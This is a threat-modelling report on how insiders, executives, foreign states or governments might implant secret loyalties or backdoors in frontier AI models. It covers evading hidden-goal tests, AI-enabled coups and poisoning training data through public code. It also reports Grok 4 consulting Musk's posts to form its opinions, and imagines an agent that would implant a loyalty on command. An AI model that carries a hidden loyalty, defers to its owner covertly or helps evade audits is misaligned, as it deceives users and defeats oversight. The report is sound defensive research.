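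Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as a moderately likely threat. They assume that severe legal consequences deter some people, but that the rest are more likely to succeed because they have legitimate access and know the systems. The assumption about deterrence is less convincing where nobody knows whether the law applies.

Banerjee also argues that a company needs to catch each person behind a secret loyalty only once. A company that finds a secret loyalty and traces it to the person who planted it can dismiss that person, support a prosecution and retrain the model with more confidence. An accidental misalignment, by contrast, may recur in the next training run even after the company catches it. The argument is strongest for a lone employee, since a foreign state that loses one recruit can look for another.

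However, this all depends on tracing the act to the right person. One unexpected login pointed to Tian, but it would have proved little on a machine that 50 people used. The company would also have to re-examine the culprit's earlier work, because firing the person does not remove anything else they planted.

Banerjee also expects that AI companies would permanently shut out a researcher caught doing this. ByteDance dismissed Tian, but the rest of the field did not shut him out. In December 2024, months after his dismissal, he won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By October 2026, investors had put nearly $30 million into his new company, which develops models that simulate the physical world.

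## Executives using their own authority

An employee who tampers with a model alone has to work around colleagues, logs and managers. An executive can assign the same work to other people and often decides who checks it. This makes tampering easier, but more people may know about it.

### How authority replaces intrusion

A chief executive who wants the company's next model to favour them could use their own authority to pursue this, without stealing a password. They could ask a post-training team to prepare the data, describe the work as a confidential project for a large customer, and move computing power to it from other teams. If a security rule requires a second approval, they could grant an exception to meet a deadline, or choose the person who approves.

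Executives can also explain away access that would look suspicious if anyone else asked for it. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar suggest that a chief executive could demand unmonitored use of the company's strongest models, citing productivity or legal liability. They think even employees who wanted to prevent this would struggle to do so.

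Executives may also influence the review of their own conduct. In AXRP's August 2025 interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says an ideal group of conspirators would include both the staff who shape a model's behaviour and the staff who test it for hidden goals. Without the testers, the others might still succeed if they could read the test code and train the model to pass. Ordinary employees would have to collude across the two teams or breach the barrier between them. A chief executive is in charge of both teams and can remove the barrier or end an investigation that either team starts.

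Few executives could do the technical work of implanting a secret loyalty themselves, so most would have to order people or AI agents to do it. Those recipients may refuse the order, ask what it is for or keep a copy.

### Whom the executive has to deceive

An executive could have staff do the work openly inside the company and deceive only outsiders. For example, a team might train an assistant to steer government customers away from policies that would hurt the company's owner, while the company tells those customers that the model is neutral. The executive could present the loyalty as one more product policy, and the staff might not regard it as wrongdoing. Banerjee and Aarne point out that news networks enforce editorial policies and social media platforms moderate content, and they consider the line between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty" already blurred in human organisations.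 Staff would not have to disguise the training data or test results from colleagues, but dozens of people would have the knowledge and documents to expose the loyalty.

The executive could instead use a few trusted people, or AI agents, and deceive the rest of the staff too. Far fewer people could then reveal the plan, but the group would have to explain the computing power it uses, keep its data out of shared storage and get the model past colleagues honestly looking for faults.

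Staff could knowingly build an obedient AI agent without knowing that an executive might later use it to implant a secret loyalty. Forethought imagines a company that builds an AI system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management successfully argues that these would reduce productivity. Implanting a loyalty may not be illegal, so the system would comply if an executive later asked it to implant one.

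### Why executives might be the likeliest principals

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar observe that even dictators depend on other people, who can refuse orders. Capable AI could remove that dependence by replacing those people. An AI company's leaders would control the AI replacements and the computing power they run on. The leaders could direct these replacements to make the next generation of models loyal, and each loyal generation could do the same to its successor. Outside auditors might fail to notice because their own AI tools were weaker, or because the company gave them too little access to the model and its training data. Eventually a government or an army might buy one of these models. For these reasons Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI project the most likely principal, ahead of government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries.

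The argument, made in April 2025, is a forecast about companies that have automated most of their research. It held that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing would be very difficult at the time, partly because the training still required so much technical work. It predicted that automation would remove that obstacle.

Banerjee and Aarne instead rank states as the most likely attackers. But their ranking also covers sabotage and crude backdoors, which an executive has little reason to want in the company's own product. They too expect executives to face "unprecedented temptation or pressure" if AI capabilities suddenly jump ahead. The two sides therefore disagree less than their rankings suggest, and neither has a record of past attempts to draw on. Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but he calls that figure "very made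 up", and it includes coups by a president as well as by a company.

### Easier and safer ways to gain influence

Executives of AI companies can already exert influence by lobbying, giving interviews, funding campaigns and openly changing how their products answer questions. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported in July 2025 that xAI had changed Grok's instructions so that it would assume viewpoints from the media were biased. Davidson cites Grok as evidence that leaders will use their models to promote their own views, and accuses Musk of doing so shamelessly. But xAI made this change in a prompt that users could read, and if a company can tilt a model openly with little harm to itself, its leaders have less reason to risk doing it secretly.

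The strength of this objection depends on what the executive wants. An open bias may be enough to win favourable coverage or promote a political cause, but it would not give an executive control over someone else's institution, because no army would knowingly buy a model that obeyed its supplier's chief executive. A secret loyalty therefore makes most sense for the most extreme aims, which few executives are likely to have. Forethought also expects many potential plotters to be opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance.

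The risk of later discovery should also discourage executives. Davidson told AXRP that someone might invent a new test five years after a model's release and run it on a stored copy of the weights. Training records might survive, and employees might run their own tests. A company has to hide what it is doing, while a president can claim legal authority and demand loyal AI systems openly. Davidson thinks this makes the task technically much harder for a company, and that some executives would feel a secret loyalty goes too far.

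Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, points out that an executive who can train a model to hide its goals from everyone else has to wonder whether it is also hiding goals from the executive. Filan thinks even a one-in-20 chance of this would make the plot a poor bet for someone with a comfortable life. Davidson replies that the company could keep its best tests private and never train the model to pass them, so the executive would have some evidence that the loyalty was real. But he accepts that a plotter would probably want to spread the model faster than rival companies spread theirs, and that fear of a disloyal model would discourage this. The fear would have less effect on reckless executives than on cautious ones.

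### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Even when a model defers to its owner, outsiders may be unable to tell whether anyone ordered it to. In July 2025, Willison (*Grok*, 2025) asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. The model's visible reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it then answered "Israel".

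The behaviour was inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, the model searched more widely and produced a long comparison of the two sides. Neither the system prompt nor the search tool's instructions told it to consult Musk's views. Willison guessed that Grok looked to Musk when asked for its opinion because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

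xAI also described the behaviour as a fault. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025), an updated prompt said on 13 July that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the model was on the way. Two days later xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

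The inconsistency and the openly displayed searches fit an accident better than a secret loyalty. However, outsiders could read the prompt but not the training data, so they could not confirm xAI's explanation. An executive who had deliberately implanted a loyalty could offer the same explanation if users noticed. The new instruction also changed only the prompt, and a prompt change may suppress a tendency without removing it from the weights.

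### What happens if staff refuse or talk

If an employee refuses an executive's request to implant a secret loyalty, the executive can ask someone else, but the employee who refused now knows about the request. Employees who agree may also change their minds later, perhaps after leaving the company.

If each person who knows about a secret loyalty has a 5% chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one of 50 people talks that year is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. For three people, it is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. The 5% is only an illustration, and the results depend heavily on it.

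Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a similar model and estimated the rate from three real scandals: the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed at America's National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee experiment, in which health officials left men with syphilis untreated; and unreliable forensic work at the FBI. The estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to 245 in a million per person per year. The table applies both the illustrative 5% and Grimes's highest estimate to groups of different sizes.

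| People who know | 5% a year, exposed within one year | 5% a year, exposed within five years | Grimes's highest rate, within one year | Grimes's highest rate, within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 54% | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 40% | 92% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 92% | Over 99.9% | 1.2% | 5.9% |

At Grimes's rates, even 50 people would probably keep the secret for years. But Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that made the rates low. For instance, the NSA estimate counts all 30,000 staff as people who knew, although most of them probably didn't. If far fewer people knew, each of them was much more likely to talk than the estimate implies. The true rate for a small group of AI researchers could be between the two sets of figures or outside them.

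Grimes's formula also differs slightly from the one used here. It gives the chance of exposure after t years as 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N, p is each person's yearly chance of talking and N is the number of people. When p is very small, the two formulas nearly agree. When p is 5% and N is 50, Grimes's formula gives about 60% in the first year instead of 92%, because it uses φ, which can never exceed 1, as the expected number of leaks per year.

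Both calculations assume that people decide independently, but in a company they often won't. One resignation might encourage others to speak, while shared loyalty or valuable shares might keep everyone quiet. In the extreme case, where either everyone talks or nobody does, 50 people are no more likely to expose the secret than one. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which also uses Grimes's model, describes the process as memoryless, meaning that the rate does not change with time. But losing a job can suddenly change a person's reasons for keeping quiet.

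*Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that people are likely to defect from a conspiracy when defecting does them little harm and rewards them well. A chief executive can use lawsuits to punish employees who defect and promotions to reward those who stay silent, though whistleblower laws give defectors some protection.

Speaking up also doesn't guarantee exposure. In the FBI case, Frederic Whitehurst wrote his superiors hundreds of letters about the faulty tests between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored the letters. An AI researcher who complained only to the executive responsible could expect to be ignored too.

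### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's emissions fraud was closer to the case where staff know and only outsiders are deceived. Around 2006, Volkswagen diesel engineers realised that a new engine could not satisfy both customers and stricter American emissions rules. One of them, James Liang, said in his guilty plea (copy on Derechos) that they planned software to cheat the official test. The software turned on the pollution controls during a test and switched them off on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A secretly loyal model might likewise behave well only while being tested.

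There is no public count of everyone who knew about the cheating. Volkswagen acknowledged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* that it had suspended eight people and disciplined three others for taking part, and had dismissed six more who either took part or failed to supervise those who did. At least 11 people inside the company therefore took part. An outside engineering firm, IAV, also knew and helped design and test the software, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

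These people kept the secret for years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen* dates the scheme from about May 2006 to November 2015 and says it involved about 590,000 vehicles in the United States. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. Automotive Fleet reports that Volkswagen learned of their results in March 2014, nearly eight years after the scheme began. When regulators confronted the company in summer 2015, it at first denied using the software, and some employees later destroyed documents.

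If 11 people had known for those eight years, and each had a 5% chance of talking per year, there was only about a 1% chance that none of them would talk. People who take part in a fraud may therefore be much less likely to talk than the illustration assumes, perhaps because they would incriminate themselves. But one case cannot establish a general rate, and the number who knew probably changed over time.

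The case also does not prove that Volkswagen's top leaders ordered the cheating. In calculating the fine, prosecutors assumed that at least one high-level person had taken part in it, condoned it or been wilfully ignorant of it. Volkswagen did not accept their analysis but agreed not to contest it in that case. An executive who wanted a loyal model might not need to order one explicitly either, if ambitious staff guessed what would please their boss.

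### FTX and Alameda

The fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX involved fewer people and deceived most of the company's staff. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm that used the exchange. FTX automatically sold the holdings of customers whose losses grew too large. The CFTC (2022), an American financial regulator, alleged that executives exempted Alameda from this process at Bankman-Fried's direction and gave it an almost unlimited line of credit.

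The privilege began as a small code change. TechYes (2023), reporting on Bankman-Fried's trial, describes a log entry from 31 July 2019 titled "OTC trades and transfers to special accounts". The change added a setting called "allow_negative", which let an account's balance fall below zero. It was logged under the name of Nishad Singh, an FTX engineer. Gary Wang, the company's co-founder, testified that it resulted from conversations in which Bankman-Fried told him to make sure Alameda's account was never liquidated. The log showed who changed the code, but it took Wang's testimony to connect the change to Bankman-Fried. Investigators could face the same problem if an engineer added training data on a chief executive's spoken instructions.

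Four people appear to have known how Alameda was using customers' money. Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, told employees on about 9 November 2022 that she, Bankman-Fried, Wang and Singh had been aware of it, according to a regulator's complaint reposted by HackerNoon. But Bankman-Fried had been telling investors since May 2019 that Alameda was just another customer with no special privileges, according to Fox Business' *SEC charges two former FTX associates for roles in crypto exchange's collapse*.

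The secret lasted about three years and three months from the change in the code, and none of the four exposed it. FTX collapsed after doubts about its own digital token led investors to withdraw billions of dollars, according to Axios' *U.S. securities regulator alleges price manipulation by FTX* (2022). If each person had a 5% chance per year of exposing the secret, four people would have had roughly even odds of keeping quiet for that long, so this case, unlike Volkswagen's, is compatible with the illustration.

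Outsiders first exposed the secrets at both companies, a possibility that Grimes's model leaves out. Cars produce fumes that a university can measure, and an exchange that has lent out its customers' money eventually cannot repay them. A secretly loyal model might produce no comparable evidence for years. Nor can anyone yet read a loyalty directly from a model's weights, the way any engineer could read code like FTX's by opening the right file. An AI company's leaders might therefore keep such a secret longer than the people at either company did, as long as everyone involved stayed silent.

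### Fewer human witnesses

Automation reduces the number of people an executive has to trust. No company has published how many employees would notice an improper order, but figures on how much work AI agents do give some indication. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

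Pistillo and colleagues also estimate that staff review less than 0.01% of what these agents do, and perhaps 0.0001% or less at Anthropic. They found no published test of how reliably human reviewers catch problems that automated monitors miss. If someone disguised an improper task as routine work, there is a good chance that no colleague would read the record, even if that person used no authority to restrict access to it.

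These figures measure shares of work, not numbers of witnesses, and agents can do more work without anyone losing their job. Anthropic says that agents lead 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that they complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the results. In most of the remaining work, people still make decisions along the way. An executive in late 2026 would therefore probably have to deceive or recruit several employees to change a major model.

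As AI agents take over development work, the people who stay involved longest may be those with the most authority. Pistillo and colleagues write that chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees make the major decisions still left to people. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people did little besides set the direction. If an executive could set the direction of such a project alone, the order would not have to go through engineers who might have questioned it.

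AI agents could still refuse or report an improper request if their developers had trained them to do so and the executive could not replace them with a helpful-only model. If they did neither, reducing the number of people who know from 50 to three would cut the yearly chance of exposure from 92% to 14%, at the illustrative rate of 5% per person. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect that between 2027 and 2028 they will become able to run AI research without human involvement. An executive could then carry out the whole project without a human accomplice, so the calculation would no longer apply.

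## Foreign intelligence services that hack, recruit or pressure staff

A foreign intelligence service has no authority inside an AI company, so it cannot order a change to a model as a chief executive could. It has to use someone else's access without the company noticing. It might break into the network, recruit or threaten an employee, or tamper with something the company buys. A state with legal power over the company could instead order it to cooperate, but then the company would know.

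### What a state can spend

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. RAND, an American research organisation, consulted 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies.

| Class of attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
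| 2. Opportunistic professionals | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4. Leading state services, ordinary operations | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5. The most capable state services, top-priority operations | 1,000 | Several years | Up to $1 billion |

The budgets understate states' resources, because an operation in the highest class can also use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. A lone employee falls in the third class, along with criminal gangs.

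RAND also defined five security levels, one for each class. A company at level 4 can probably stop an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence service, but it would need level 5 to stop one of the service's top priorities. The levels are a rough guide, since the classes are points on a continuous scale and the experts sometimes disagreed significantly. In 2024 RAND warned that if AI advanced quickly, companies would need to invest far more in security than they seemed likely to.

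### Stealing a model and changing one

RAND's levels describe protection against attackers who steal, copy or imitate a model's weights, and its report leaves out tampering. A sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, also deals with secrecy, covering 44 ways to obtain the techniques behind a model. Banerjee and Aarne say that no equivalent framework exists for protecting a model from tampering. A company could therefore reach level 4 against theft without knowing whether it could stop the same attacker from altering its training data.

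Planting a secret loyalty is harder than stealing files in three respects. The implanter usually needs permission to change files, not just read them. The change must survive later training and testing. It also stays in the company's systems, where someone may find it months later, whereas a thief has succeeded once the files are outside the company.

Implanting a secret loyalty may in one respect be easier to hide than stealing a model's weights, because it can involve far less data. RAND notes that the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which helps a company notice someone copying them. The 60,000 conversations in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, at an assumed 5 kilobytes each, would take up 300 megabytes, less than a thousandth of a terabyte. An alarm for huge transfers out of the company would not detect a small addition to a dataset inside it.

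Stealing a model's weights can also help a state tamper with the model, because it could practise implanting a loyalty in the copy and test whether the loyalty worked as intended. But the state would still have to get the altered model, or the data that produced it, into the company. Evidence that states can steal from AI companies is therefore only indirect evidence that they could implant a loyalty.

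### Breaking into the network

An intruder who takes over an engineer's account gets that engineer's permissions and may be able to use them to reach other systems. Unlike the engineer, the intruder must first work out how the company trains its models and which files matter.

Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack set in 2028. Chinese operatives trick staff at an American company into giving up their credentials and study how the company filters its training data. They then place text that will pass the filters in public code repositories. The resulting coding assistant adds subtle security flaws to American software, and the company finds out nine months after release. The intruders use their access to make an attack through public data more reliable and never change a file inside the company, so a company that guarded only against internal edits to its training data would miss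 them.

Security staff can discover an intrusion from unusual logins, unfamiliar software or an account that suddenly opens files unrelated to its owner's job. The last sign is useful only if the company normally limits what each person can see. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes how OpenAI allowed wide access for years. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that most of its code was in one repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

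Some staff had warned OpenAI's leaders that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work, including the weights, outside that repository and under strict controls. According to one of Reuters' sources, the company also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. The warnings mostly concerned secrecy and don't establish that an intruder could have edited a model, though reading the code would have made it easier to learn where to try.

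### Recruiting or placing an employee

An intelligence service can recruit someone already in a useful job or help one of its own people get hired. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reproduces RAND's list of such methods, which includes bribes, extortion and the placement of job candidates. A recruit already has permissions, a plausible reason to use them and knowledge of how the company works. The recruit can change no more than any other employee in the same job, but the service can supply the expertise, computing power and money that someone acting alone would lack.

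An employee's link to a foreign state may be visible only outside the company, in payments, travel or private messages. An employer can see what its staff do on its own systems but generally has no right to examine their bank accounts. Police and intelligence agencies sometimes can, so finding these links is partly a job for governments.

#### The Twitter employees who served Saudi Arabia

In November 2019 the US Department of Justice accused two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, of obtaining users' private information for Saudi Arabia. Saudi representatives wanted the email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth of people who had criticised the government. A third man, Ahmed Almutairi, allegedly arranged meetings and carried messages between the employees and Saudi officials. Courthouse News reported that the employees received a luxury watch, cash and other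 benefits.

A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent and of other crimes. That December a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000. His case was still before the courts at the end of 2025. Alzabarah, an engineer whom prosecutors accused of looking up more than 6,000 accounts, flew to Saudi Arabia in December 2015, the day after Twitter confronted him. American courts have not tried him or Almutairi.

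This is the clearest case of a state recruiting staff at a technology company, and it was cheap. The sum Abouammo had to forfeit is about 2.4% of the $10 million budget that RAND assumes for an ordinary operation by a leading service. But the two men only had to look up information. A state that wanted to implant a secret loyalty would need to recruit someone who could alter a model, and far fewer employees can do that.

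#### Linwei Ding

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whose espionage convictions a judge overturned in August 2026, shows how hard it can be to connect an insider to a state. According to the indictment, Ding began copying confidential files in May 2022. Google discovered this only at the end of December 2023, when it checked his past network activity after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company.

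In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said he had taken thousands of pages for the benefit of China. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, later acquitted him of economic espionage. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government, or that he meant to give its officials the secrets. Ding had applied to a Chinese government-sponsored talent programme, according to Business Today (2026), but Chhabria found the evidence insufficient to prove that he intended to benefit the state.

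The seven theft convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*), but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Miller (2026) reports the fine as $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, while Business Today reports it as $25,000.

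Ding's case is a proven theft by an employee who had his own business, and courts have held no state responsible for it. It shows that one person could copy files from one of the world's most technically capable companies for months before anyone noticed. Like the Twitter employees, Ding took information but changed nothing, so the case is little evidence of whether Google would have noticed an altered dataset.

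#### The recording device at OpenAI

The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations in the newest case at a frontier developer, which is still open. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an encrypted audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Security footage showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company since July 2025, near the room on several dates, though he was not authorized to attend meetings there. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October.

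Alfozan is charged with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with spying for Saudi Arabia, but they say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI venture. They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the United States, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). In a filing described in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors left open whether Alfozan wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both.

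Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail because he might flee. At that hearing, Tse also questioned a letter in which the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay whatever bail the court set. On 24 November, Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence's motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors answered that their investigation was not over, as Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports. No court has yet decided whether he is guilty.

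If the allegations are true, OpenAI found the device quickly because it was a physical object in a room that people used. An extra file in a training dataset would not stand out in the same way. OpenAI could also see only part of the alleged preparations. Prosecutors say that Alfozan used an internal OpenAI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, but used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a recorder. A developer that monitors what its staff ask AI systems to do can see requests made through its internal tools, but may never see those made through a relative's outside account.

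The Next Web mentions two other criminal cases around the AI industry in 2026, involving a detained Nvidia employee and a charged co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. Both are less relevant here because they concern illegal hardware exports. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a foreign state used an employee to alter a frontier model.

### Threats against employees and their families

A state could threaten to expose an employee's debts or affair, imprison a relative or take away a passport. This would give it the same access as a bribe, but through an unwilling employee. RAND includes extortion among its routes, though none of the three cases above involved a proven threat. No well-documented example from a frontier AI developer is public, so the risk at these companies is inferred from how governments behave elsewhere.

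AI developers hire researchers from all over the world, so a state may be able to find an employee in a sensitive post and threaten parents or siblings who live within its borders. But a coerced employee has a strong reason to seek help, unlike a recruit who is happy to be paid. The employee may also work badly, delay or leave deliberate clues. This would make it harder to implant a loyalty, which can take many attempts and much careful testing.

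The plot is most likely to be discovered if the employee tells someone, and whether they do depends on what they expect to happen next. An employee who thinks the company will dismiss them and that no government will protect their family may decide to comply. A company could encourage staff to come forward by letting them report threats in confidence, moving them to less sensitive work without punishment and contacting the authorities on their behalf.

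Nationality is a poor warning sign. Most employees with relatives abroad will never receive a threat, and suspicion from their employer would make them less willing to report one. Focusing on nationality would also miss people like Abouammo, who was an American citizen.

### Compromising a supplier

AI companies buy training examples, use software written by others and rent computers. If a company is too well defended, a state can attack one of these suppliers instead. A compromised firm that writes post-training examples could deliver poisoned ones directly. A compromised software library might give an intruder a way into the systems that run it, but a contractor with access only to documents would be useful mainly for spying.

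The best evidence that states can do this comes from ordinary software. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers secretly altered an update to Orion, a network management program made by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the intruders exploited a much smaller number of them, including several US government departments. The tampering went unnoticed for months, until the security company FireEye investigated an intrusion into its own network and traced it to the update.

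The SolarWinds attack resembles implanting a secret loyalty more closely than the theft cases do, because the attackers changed a product, the company's Orion software, got past its checks and left the software working normally for customers. But the code they added to Orion ran exactly as they wrote it. A poisoned training example has to get past the developer's filters, and nobody can fully predict how it will then affect the model. A state would probably need access to the finished model, or a close copy, to check whether the poisoning had worked.

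If a supplier is compromised, it might notice the intruder, or the developer might find that a delivery differs from what it ordered. But the developer may assume that the supplier checked its staff and data, while the supplier does not know how the developer will use them. When the tampering is discovered, each company may have only some of the records needed to trace it.

### Why states might be the most likely attackers

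Banerjee and Aarne rank states first among those who might attack a model's integrity because states have strong strategic incentives, have large resources, and have attacked critical technology before. They cite Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and Triton, malware that targeted the control systems of industrial plants.

Foreign states have more incentive to subvert AI models as governments rely more on them. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of American federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. The potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. A state that subverted a widely used model might influence intelligence analysis or weaken military software without attacking each agency separately. Such access would be worth much less to an employee with a grudge, or even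 to most executives.

Past attacks are weaker evidence that a state would implant secret loyalties in particular. Stuxnet shows that a state will alter a system and conceal the damage, since it sent normal readings to the operators while the machines were failing. But its makers wanted to break equipment, while a model with a secret loyalty has to keep working well. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage of AI models unlikely at current capabilities, partly because they saw no urgent race between the United States and China. That may change, as the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, was already speaking of a "global super intelligence race" in October 2026.

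States can also steal weights or research, which is easier than planting a loyalty and useful at once. A planted loyalty might fail in training or disappear from the next model. An intelligence service with a good recruit inside a company might prefer to have that person collect secrets for years rather than risk exposure by tampering. The known cases of insiders at technology companies fit this preference, though theft may also be easier to detect and prosecute than tampering.

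States seem the most likely to try some kind of attack on a model. It is less clear that they are the most likely to implant a broad secret loyalty, because company leaders have better access.

### What holds a state back

A state identified as responsible for a hack can expect sanctions, expulsions of its diplomats or an operation against its own systems. The United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions in response to the SolarWinds hack and other Russian conduct. Such penalties do a state some harm, but nobody who ordered the SolarWinds operation went to an American prison.

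These penalties also require someone to connect the act to the state. An intruder can work through computers in other countries, and a recruit may not know which service is paying. Even identifying the person may not establish whether a state was involved. Investigators identified a suspect in both the Ding and Alfozan cases, but prosecutors have not proved that a government directed either man, and it is possible that none did. Governments can retaliate on weaker evidence than a criminal court requires, though they risk punishing the wrong state.

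Another restraint is the scarcity of good hacking tools. The most valuable are zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. Stuxnet used four of them. Once defenders discover an exploit, the maker can fix the flaw and the tool loses much of its value everywhere. Banerjee and Aarne note that a state has a limited supply of these exploits and may not want to waste them on lower-priority targets. But a frontier AI company is unlikely to remain a low priority, and a service that can bribe an employee may not need an exploit. AI systems that find such flaws cheaply could weaken this restraint further, unless developers use the same systems to fix the flaws first.

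### Why catching one agent is not enough

If a company catches an employee working for a foreign state, the state can still pursue the loyalty through someone else, whereas catching an employee who acted alone removes the person who wanted it. In the Twitter case, Abouammo left the company in May 2015, but according to prosecutors Alzabarah continued to look up accounts until that November.

Repeated attempts can overcome good security. Suppose a company stops 80% of attempts to implant a loyalty. Someone who can try only once has a 20% chance of success, but a state that makes five independent attempts has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of succeeding at least once. If the company stops 95%, the state's chance over five attempts falls to about 23%. These percentages are invented, and real attempts are not independent, because a company that catches one agent will look harder for others, while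 the state learns from each failure.

Banerjee argues that a company needs to catch each attacker only once, but accepts that this is less true of states, which are hard to prosecute and hard to remove completely from a network. Exposure still makes another attempt harder. Banerjee also expects several states to have covert access to frontier AI companies by the time AI can do AI research by itself. If so, a company that finds one foreign agent should search for others, including agents of other states.

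## Governments that compel a developer to comply

A government that wants a loyal model can also make the developer build one. It might issue a legal order, buy a stake in the company, hold back a licence or threaten to cancel contracts. For customers abroad, a company under such pressure is a route for a foreign state to influence the models they use without hacking or bribing anyone. Banerjee and Aarne omit this route from their list of ways a state could gain access.

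### How compulsion differs from infiltration

An AI company's security is designed to stop changes the company has not approved, but a company under government compulsion approves the change itself. Its engineers prepare the data, its managers sign off on the work, and the project appears in the logs as authorised. The government gains the same access as the company's leaders and can add its own money and specialists.

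More people would know about a secret loyalty if a state compelled the developer to implant it than if the state used a spy, because the work would involve officials, executives, company lawyers and at least a few engineers. But a secrecy order can make disclosure a crime, so anyone who talked would risk prison as well as their job. The company may also have to mislead investigators, whom it would have good reason to help if it had caught a spy.

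A government could issue a standing order requiring the company to build the same secret loyalty into every new model, whereas a recruited employee may have to tamper with each one again.

A company ordered to implant a loyalty can fight the order in court, withdraw the product or deliberately do the work badly. Because training a loyalty into a model is unreliable even for people who want it to work, officials might struggle to tell whether an attempt failed because of reluctant engineers or technical problems. A government can also compel only companies with staff, property or customers within its reach, and would have to infiltrate the rest.

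| | Infiltration | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the change | A recruit or intruder | The company's own staff |
| What company security can do | Block the change or detect it | Very little, since the company has authorised it |
| Who knows | The state and perhaps one employee | Officials, executives, lawyers and some engineers |
| Why they keep quiet | Fear of arrest | A secrecy order, or fear of losing a licence or contracts |
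| What happens with the next model | The state needs access again | The same order may apply |
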